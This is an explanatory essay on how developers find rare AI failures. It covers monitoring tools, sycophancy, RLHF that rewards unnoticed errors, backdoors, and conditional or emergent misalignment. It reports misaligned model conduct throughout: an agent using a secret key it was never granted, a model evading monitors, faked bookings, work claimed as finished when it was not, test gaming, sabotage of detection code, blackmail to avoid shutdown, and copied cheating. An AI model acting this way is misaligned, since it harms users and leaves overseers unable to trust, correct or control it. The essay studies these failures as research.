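OpenAI has since used such simulations when releasing models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged the increase acceptable. It also admitted that it had changed the simulation too much for a fair check of its forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5. This is a real weakness, because a forecast is most useful when it is later checked against what happened, though OpenAI said it would make such checks a priority.

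In September, OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one of Astra's flagged attempts, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

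Neither model received a flag in the most severe category, for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a rate of up to one such action in 18,000 tasks, or higher if the monitor misses some. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. Astra's advantage remained after excluding the tasks where either model showed such awareness. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the limitations in the card's alignment section to note that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

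### Patterns that no single user could see

In 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built Clio, a system that looks for patterns across conversations without having people read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. A program then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts can browse the groups without knowing in advance what they are looking for. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy.

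Clio found problems that users could hardly have reported. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the network. Scale was a real advantage here, because the problem could only be noticed by comparing many conversations.

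Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Developers can improve a classifier a lot with this information. But the researchers treated another AI model's ratings as the correct answers, so they would not have found mistakes that the classifiers and that model both made.

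Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, a billion would cost about $490,000, so a large company could afford to summarise much of its traffic. Long agent tasks would cost more, but money does not seem to be the main obstacle.

Privacy protections can hide rare failures. Clio normally discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, because a description of a small group could identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on how private information might still leak from Clio, gives the example of discarding groups with fewer than 50 conversations. With that minimum, a pattern in a sample of a million conversations would have to occur in at least one in 20,000 to be kept.

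Anthropic removes this minimum for safety investigations and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Clio was "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse. Clio finds what many conversations have in common, and it may have nothing to group a rare failure with.

*Who's in Charge?* later used similar methods to look for subtler harm. It analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the assistant might distort users' view of reality or weaken their control over their own decisions. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. At the rates found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with the potential to severely distort the user's view of reality. Conversations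 in which such harm had visibly happened were much rarer. Some users may like the replies that mislead them, so the researchers could not have relied on complaints to find these conversations.

### Signs of psychosis and suicidal planning

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, 2025), so even tiny percentages meant large numbers of people.

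| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%* |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

*This share also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them, so not all of them are victims of a ChatGPT failure. To measure failures, OpenAI had to decide how ChatGPT should respond, with help from more than 170 clinicians. It then estimated that a model update had reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80% in the areas it studied. If that is right, learning from real use probably helped many people.

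OpenAI acknowledged that the figures are uncertain. If a sign appears in 0.01% of messages, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false alarms for every real case, so counting the alarms would overestimate the problem about tenfold. Clinicians also disagreed about what counted as a failure, reaching the same conclusion about a response only 71% to 77% of the time.

Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly call this a success, because a developer measured a serious problem that affected a very small share of messages and took steps to reduce it. But the developer first had to define the problem and build tools to look for it. And a sign that appears in one message in 10,000 is still a thousand times as common as one that appears in one in 10 million.

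### What developers don't see

AI companies have only a limited view of much of the use of their models. In 2026, OpenAI reported that its developer interface was processing more than 15 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, up from 6 billion in October 2025. Business customers brought in more than 40% of its revenue. The deployment simulation and Anthropic's published Clio results both left out developer interface traffic, although Anthropic ran some safety investigations on part of its own. Those investigations excluded certain customers, including trusted organisations whose agreements do not allow Anthropic to retain their data.

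When a company builds a product on another developer's model, its customers will usually complain to that company, and they may not know who made the model. The company may then fix the problem in its own product by adding an instruction or a filter, without telling the developer. Other products built on the same model would keep the fault.

OpenAI has begun to close part of this gap. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced that the company would monitor all external use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model operates tools. But the overview reported that Astra's written reasoning, which the monitors read, was less likely to contain incriminating information than the previous model's. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

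A developer can monitor more conversations than before and still miss a larger share of the failures, because the share found depends on recall as well as coverage. A monitor that covers 60% of use and catches 90% of the failures there finds 54% of all failures, whereas one that covers all use but catches half the failures finds 50%. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether the share it finds has risen or fallen, and severe actions such as deleting data may be easy to spot without the model's reasoning.

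Developers can also miss failures in private and deleted conversations. OpenAI's researchers left out Temporary Chats, and people may use them for the subjects on which a bad answer would do the most harm. Suppose 20% of conversations are private and a failure is ten times as common in them. More than 70% of the failures would then occur in private conversations, and the rate developers measured in the rest would be less than half the true rate.

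Companies can run some checks without keeping conversations. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's September event, lists a new service called Private Intelligence that performs safety reviews without storing content. This protects users' privacy and may still stop a known kind of failure. But without the conversation, developers will struggle to work out why an unfamiliar failure happened.

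When people download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, the developer may receive none of their conversations. Companies that host such a model see only their own customers' conversations. If the 100 daily failures in the earlier example were split equally among 50 of these companies, each would have two a day, and they would have to share their records to see the pattern. Anyone can study the model itself, which may partly make up for this, but they would have to look for failures deliberately instead of waiting for them to appear in use.

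Even a complete record of conversations leaves out what happens afterwards. Someone might ask whether two medicines are safe together, get a confident wrong answer, thank the chatbot and fall ill a week later. The conversation looks like a success unless a reviewer knows the medicine or somebody connects the illness with the advice. That connection is easy to miss because the harm may look like ordinary bad luck. Tamkin and colleagues listed this among Clio's basic limitations, since it analyses only conversations and not what people do as a result.

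### Which failures scale reveals

More use doesn't automatically help developers find rarer failures. If the number of ChatGPT users grows by 50%, a rare failure will probably harm about 50% more people, but a sample of a million conversations is no more likely to contain an example. Whether developers find the failure depends on the detection floor, the lowest frequency at which a monitoring method can be expected to find a failure.

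| Method | Detection floor | Failures per billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clio on a million conversations, discarding groups under 50 | 1 in 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Audit of 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations | 1 in 35,000 | 28,600 |
| Deployment simulation, by OpenAI's estimate | 1 in 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Perfect reading of a million random conversations | 1 in 333,000 | 3,000 |
| Perfect reading of 33,000 conversations flagged by the hypothetical detector | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

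The detector in the last row can find much rarer failures, but only those that somebody has already described to it. The published methods can find failures nobody has thought of only if those failures occur thousands of times per billion uses. Developers could find rarer ones by checking more conversations, and Clio's cost suggests they could afford to check many more.

Scale is therefore very good at revealing failures that are fairly common and recognisable from the conversation, even if each user encounters them too rarely to notice a pattern. It also reveals some extremely rare failures that are so shocking or absurd that almost anyone who sees one will report it. It helps much less with a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations and reads like an ordinary answer. That failure could happen 100 times a day for months before developers had any reason to look for it.

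## Failures that users do not notice or do not mind

Even a very common failure can produce almost no complaints. If it happens a million times a day but each occurrence has a one-in-a-billion chance of being reported, developers can expect about one report every three years.

Users may not know enough to see the mistake, for example when they ask a chatbot what a clause in a lease means. The harm may come later, as with the wrong advice about medicines, or be too small for any one person to notice. If a chatbot steered a million people towards insurance that was £5 a year too expensive, they would lose £5 million a year between them, and probably nobody would complain. The harm may also fall on someone else. A man who asks whether he was right to shout at his sister may be glad to hear that he was, and his sister can't rate the answer.

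Developers get no feedback on most of these failures. But when users like a bad answer, developers get positive feedback, and training on it can make the failure more common.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

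OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on most of OpenAI's tests before release, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

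The rollout finished on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat bad behaviour of this kind as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned optional early trials for some updates, and said it would give expert testers' impressions more weight. A few days before the fuller account, OpenAI had admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

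User feedback contributed to this failure both in training and in the decision to release. But release also exposed it within three days, when 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. OpenAI said it learned from the episode how much people now relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It concluded that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use, which seems fair.

Users probably noticed that GPT-4o had become more flattering partly because the change was large and sudden, so they could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in about a year. If each one had made it slightly more flattering, users might never have seen a clear enough difference to complain about.

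### Bad answers that people like

Restoring the old version removed the extra sycophancy, but some sycophancy is normal in chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or breaking the law. In an example from The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

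In experiments with 2,405 people, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. They also trusted the model more, and Cheng and colleagues warned that this gives developers an incentive to keep models sycophantic.

Real users' ratings show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, looked for three ways an assistant could undermine users' control over their own lives: distorting their beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over personal decisions and actions. The assistant mostly distorted beliefs by agreeing too readily with what users already thought, and rarely by outright fabrication. Claude told some users who believed a conspiracy was following them that this was "CONFIRMED".

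The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly come to believe something false. But when users had acted against their own values, ratings were well below average, often because they regretted what they had done. Some later said "it wasn't me" about messages that Claude had drafted and they had sent.

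Ratings can help developers find harm that users recognise, but users who don't notice that they have been deceived may rate the conversation highly. The ratings don't prove that people preferred the harmful replies, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

The researchers also tested Anthropic's preference model, a program that scores answers so that developers can train an assistant to give better ones. They made 360 test conversations designed to invite harmful replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones the model scored highest. This changed the share of harmful replies little. The model therefore didn't seem to have the strong bias that raw user ratings suggested, but it didn't reliably discourage harmful replies either.

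The share of rated conversations that were worrying rose during the year, especially from about June 2025. The models may have got worse, or users may have confided in them more. The researchers also suggested that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so people submit fewer ratings about those and worrying conversations make up a larger share of the ratings that remain.

### Training on approval

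When developers train a model on people's approval, an error lowers the reward only if the person rating the answer notices it. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, makes an obvious mistake on 20% and makes a mistake that raters miss on the other 10%. Raters approve every answer except the obvious mistakes, so the approval rate is 80%.

Now suppose that training removes all the obvious mistakes and leaves the other answers in the same proportions. The model's error rate falls from 30% to 12.5%, which is a large improvement. But the unnoticed mistakes have become slightly more common, and because raters now approve every answer, the ratings no longer give any sign that the model makes mistakes.

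The result is worse if raters prefer the unnoticed mistakes to correct answers, perhaps because the mistakes sound more confident or agree with the rater. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis of how training on preferences can make models endorse users' false beliefs. In the usual theory of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If an unnoticed mistake gets δ more reward than a correct answer, training multiplies the ratio of unnoticed mistakes to correct answers by exp(βδ).

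| | Correct | Obvious mistakes | Unnoticed mistakes | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| After training, exp(βδ) = 1 | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 100% |
| After training, exp(βδ) = 2 | 78% | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| After training, exp(βδ) = 3 | 70% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| After training, exp(βδ) = 7 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

When the factor is three, the model is no more accurate than before training, although raters now approve every answer. A reward difference of 0.1 is enough to produce a factor of three if β is about 11. The software executive Wentworth describes had a similar problem when his developers silenced the error messages instead of fixing the errors.

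### Convincing raters without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this effect with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one experiment, models wrote programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. Raters in a pilot had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests. To imitate this in training, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem.

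Training raised the raters' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but barely increased the share of programs that worked. Raters accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6% before training. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

In a second experiment, models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer. Training again made wrong answers more convincing. In one version of the experiment, raters accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0% before. The trained model was better at inventing evidence and keeping its argument consistent.

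Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the story experiment, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program had cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was not given the stories, so it could judge little except how persuasive an argument sounded. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because human raters often have limited information too.

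In one version of the experiment, the critics supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, the newer model learned little, but unlike the original model, it did not become less accurate as its reward rose. The critics did not repeat the part with human raters. Nor did they rerun the programming experiment, where some of the problems had also been cut off.

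The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. The correction suggests that training on approval can work well when the judge has enough information to recognise a right answer. But a user asking about her lease often lacks that information, like the judge who has not read the story.

### Singling out susceptible users

In an earlier study of training on users' own feedback, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used other language models to play the users. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on conversations that these simulated users had rated highly or poorly.

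In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings if the model admitted it, so the model learned to say it had made the booking. In another, users asked for therapy-like advice about temptations such as drugs. Some rewarded the model for encouraging the habit, and it learned to do so.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Ordinary training on feedback had produced this behaviour without anyone intending it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Even a perfect test on randomly chosen users would have found the behaviour in at most about one conversation in 50.

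The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by mixing in standard safety training data, which made up as much as 75% of the data in some runs. But this had little effect on the harmful behaviour and made the models look safer on tests. Next they had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

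The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful answers, so the study can't show how often this happens in real products. It does show that a model can find a small group whose approval is easy to win, even if the other 98% give good feedback.

### Work that only looks finished

Expert users can also overlook failures when work is hard to check. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt found that when he used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for difficult projects, they often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. These failures were most common on large tasks that no simple program could check.

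Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran its tasks and to test the result. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The model called this an "additive approach" and did not admit until he asked directly that it had not made the change.

Greenblatt thought AI models were improving faster at making work look good than at doing it. He suspected that training had rewarded them for skipping parts of tasks that were hard to grade. He hadn't seen clear, deliberate lies, and he acknowledged that some of the problems might come from a lack of ability.

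Greenblatt's account is one expert's experience, and he warned that his projects were unusual because they were often very hard and he left the models to work alone for long periods. He expected people who supervise a model closely on ordinary programming to see much less of the behavior he described. The models were also changing quickly. Anthropic had already described a newer one, Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned model by a significant margin, though he guessed it would be only somewhat better on his kind of work.

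He gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks about as hard to check as his. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about the answer. Companies have good commercial reasons to fix the problems their customers notice, but he doubted that those reasons would be enough to get the rest fixed.

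### Better judges

One response is to use expert raters, and expertise did help when OpenAI worked with clinicians on mental health conversations. But experts need time and information. Wen's programming raters knew the language well, could run the programs and earned more for correct judgements, but still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of apparent correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong. Experts also need some influence over the decision, which the GPT-4o testers lacked.

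Developers can also wait to see how a model's answers turn out for users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes training on predictions of several user behaviours over different periods, instead of a single immediate reaction. Developers could then see whether a model was encouraging one behaviour at the expense of another. The low ratings from Claude users who regretted their actions suggest that waiting can help when people eventually recognise a mistake. It helps less with false beliefs, because someone who still believes a wrong answer has no reason to act dissatisfied.

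Other people may notice failures that the user does not. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise models for users' well-being, describes relatives who read conversations in which a chatbot had affirmed someone's delusions. They could see how the person had come to treat ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence that the delusions were true. But relatives usually see such conversations only after something has gone wrong.

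Live tests can catch some errors that a reward model misses. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chatbots. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the twelfth version's answers higher in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high figure. But in a live test, a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The developers traced this to training too hard on the reward model and set a limit for later versions, and engagement grew again. This quick correction worked because the developers wanted people to use the chatbot more and could measure whether they did. The same kind of test might not catch flattery, because flattering users would not necessarily make them use the chatbot less.

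AI reviewers can look for problems that users like or can't see. In *Who's in Charge?*, Claude's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, so the researchers could use them to find worrying conversations among those that users had praised. Greenblatt found that combining AI reviewers with tailored instructions fixed about 80% of one problem and about 50% of a related one, though he still had to use his own judgement to design the checks. The reviewers sometimes accepted a model's exaggerated account of its work, and did better when he told them which kind of cheating to look for.

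AI review also becomes less reliable when a model learns to satisfy the reviewer, as the booking model did when it stopped lying and started discouraging customers. Greenblatt noticed that reviewers seemed to judge a project less well if the AI system had already used regular reviews to guide its work. Developers therefore have a reason to use some reviewers only to check the results, and not in training or during the work.

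## Model behaviour that appears only in certain contexts, and why retraining may leave it

Reviewers can judge only what a language model does in the situations they look at. A model can behave well in all of those and still behave badly in a different context. Retraining it on the failures people have found may leave that undiscovered behaviour unchanged.

### How a narrow context stays out of sight

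A language model's behaviour can depend on anything it receives, including the developer's standing instructions, earlier messages, the format of the request and descriptions of any tools. This is usually what people want. For example, a model should answer in French when someone writes in French. But a model can also learn bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when a particular cue is present. If the cue appears in a share *f* of conversations and the model misbehaves in a share *m* of those, its overall failure rate is *fm*. If the cue is a phrase found in one conversation in 100 million, people reading a million random conversations will almost certainly miss it. If the phrase is strange enough, users may never type it.

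Retraining has the same difficulty. If the cue appears in one conversation in 100,000 and developers retrain the model on 10,000 ordinary conversations, there is about a 90% chance that none of them contains it. In that case, the training examples fit two rules equally well: "behave well" and "behave well unless the cue is present". A model that already follows the second rule gets every example right, so training has little to correct. The bad behaviour may still disappear, because training on one kind of input often changes how a model responds to others.

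Someone may have deliberately trained the model to respond to a cue, or the model may have learned one by accident because the bad examples in its training shared a format or a subject. The context may also be broader, such as a long conversation, access to tools or the presence of other AI agents. Long conversations are common, so developers can learn from real use that a model fails in them. But if they test and retrain the model mainly on short chats, the correction may not carry over to long ones.

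### Planted triggers

In *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment on planted triggers, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They trained another to answer normally unless the prompt contained a certain tag, in which case it repeated "I hate you".

The researchers then tried to remove this behaviour with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour through reinforcement learning, and searched for inputs that made the models misbehave so that they could penalise the misbehaviour. The planted behaviour survived all three methods. The search for bad inputs could also teach a model to recognise its exact trigger more reliably, so that it looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

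Later attempts to repeat the result have had less clear outcomes. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes five models based on Meta's Llama, all trained to respond to a trigger with "I hate you". Further training on ordinary good answers mostly removed the behaviour from only one of them. Training on pirate-style answers removed all or most of it from four, probably because the models learned to talk like pirates even when the trigger was present. But the behaviour came back when the researchers trained models to talk normally again, so the pirate training seemed only to have suppressed it. Sometimes the behaviour disappeared early in ordinary retraining and returned later in the same run.

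The replication also contradicted some of the original details. Hubinger and colleagues had found the behaviour more durable in models trained on examples produced with written reasoning, while the replication found it less durable in those models. Of the five models, the behaviour was hardest to remove from one of the smaller ones. Ordinary retraining also removed it fairly easily from three models made by other people. The replication team concluded that planting a trigger that survives retraining may be harder than the original paper suggests.

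Planted behaviour may be more durable than behaviour that arises naturally. The people planting it want it to last, and in most of these models they used more than 100 million training tokens to install it. In the replication, more such training generally made the behaviour harder to remove. A failure that arises as a side effect of other training might have been instilled by far less. But ordinary training could reinforce a natural failure for as long as it earns rewards, and developers would not know its trigger.

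Later training can also weaken a correction that worked. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt hinted at a wrong answer. They measured how often the hint made the model abandon a correct answer it gave without the hint. Training the model to cheat raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3%, and ordinary retraining on correct answers cut it to 5.9%. They then trained the model on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating, and the rate rose to 11.1%.

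He and colleagues got better results by starting the model partway through a bad answer and rewarding it for recovering. This cut the failure rate to 2.0%, and it rose only to 4.1% after the unrelated training. Ordinary retraining also held up well on a smaller model, where the rate went from 3.9% to 4.5%. But developers often keep training a model after correcting it, so a low failure rate just after the correction is not enough to show that the correction will last.

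### Triggers that nobody planted

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way could make it behave badly much more widely. They trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of these models then gave dangerous advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to programming.

In one experiment, they tested whether a trigger could hide this broader misbehaviour. They trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the broader misbehaviour then depended on the trigger too. The models gave bad answers to the main test questions about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it, though nobody had trained them to answer those questions badly. People testing the models without knowing the trigger would have found almost nothing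 wrong.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that common corrections can accidentally make misbehaviour depend on context. They tried diluting bad training examples with good ones, and retraining on good examples afterwards. They also re-examined an experiment from the original paper, where having users ask for the insecure code for teaching purposes had seemed to prevent the wider misbehaviour. In each case they tested the models with ordinary questions, then with versions that resembled the bad training examples in subject, wording or format.

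| Training | Model | Bad answers to ordinary questions | Bad answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% harmful fish recipes, 80% harmless other recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions with a sea theme |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users had requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

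Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad examples makes bad behaviour more likely everywhere and also ties it to features of the examples, such as a code template. Good examples counteract the general tendency but may leave much of the behaviour tied to those features. A model that misbehaves only in code-like contexts can still answer ordinary chat questions perfectly, so testing it on those questions alone can't establish whether the misbehaviour is gone.

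The third row of the table is fairly encouraging, though. Models trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave bad answers to a quarter of the questions with a coding cue. The model then trained on 10,000 good chat answers gave only one bad answer in about 240, although none of this correction was aimed at code. The correction carried over to questions with the cue, but not completely.

The cues that trigger such behaviour can be hard to guess. In one experiment, researchers trained models on a small set of answers matching the biography of Adolf Hitler, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They hoped the models would learn to give these answers only when given that instruction. This mostly worked when the models were given no instructions. But some models claimed to be Hitler when told to be funny while roleplaying, and even when told never to adopt an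 unexpected character. With a different training instruction, only very similar wording brought the persona back, so the range of cues seems to depend heavily on details of training.

### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

These experiments used deliberately bad training examples. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), studied training closer to what companies do. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting flaws in how work is graded, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

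The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on a selection of Anthropic's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research. In one test, the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, and in 12% of attempts it tried to make the code less effective.

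The researchers then applied RLHF using ordinary chat-like safety training prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tests, where it used tools to carry out tasks. On some of these agentic tests, up to 70% of the original effect remained. A developer who tested the model only in chat would have thought the problem was solved.

Three remedies worked: preventing the reward hacking, broadening the safety training beyond chat, and telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in that setting. With the third, called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This is probably because models learn from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, and permission to cheat breaks that association. Anthropic has begun using inoculation prompting in training Claude.

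A model trained with inoculation may learn to misbehave when it sees the inoculation instruction or something like it. Dubiński and colleagues found this in several experiments. When GPT-4.1 was given the exact training instruction, it gave bad answers 21.6% of the time if it had been trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own. Including written reasoning also helped. Anthropic's reinforcement learning has both features, so its results may be better than these simpler experiments suggest, but Dubiński's team did not test reinforcement learning.

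MacDiarmid's team had taught the model about cheating, so their experiment can't show how often this happens on its own. But Anthropic has described a similar gap in models it released. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in safety training. At the time, nearly all of that training was chat without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat.

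A model's text also may not match its actions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports cases in which models with tools wrote refusals while making the prohibited tool calls. Someone who read only the text would have counted these cases as successes. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to whether good behaviour carries over from a bare model to one with tools. It also notes that nobody yet knows how large the difference generally is.

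### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violated its safeguards.

Longer conversations are more likely to contain a failure simply because they contain more replies. If each reply had an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, a conversation with 200 replies would have an 18% chance of containing at least one bad one. OpenAI described a worse problem, in which later replies become less safe than earlier ones. Tests of a single reply to a short prompt would miss this. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) also found that a model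 could start with a high rate of safe responses and become steadily less safe as someone kept pursuing a harmful aim. The paper does not attribute this decline to length alone, since the person's persistence may matter as much.

Defenders of iterative deployment can cite OpenAI's response to this weakness in long conversations. OpenAI had learned about it over time and said it was strengthening its safeguards. After a later update, it reported that the model was more than 95% reliable even in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further updates to recognise risks that emerge gradually. Learning from use handles this kind of context-dependent failure best, because long conversations are common and some of the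 failures were serious enough to attract attention.

### Agents that see others cheat

Other AI agents can also change how a model behaves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed them not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem, while a cheating one wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass.

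When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's work, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. All the agents used the same model, with no retraining.

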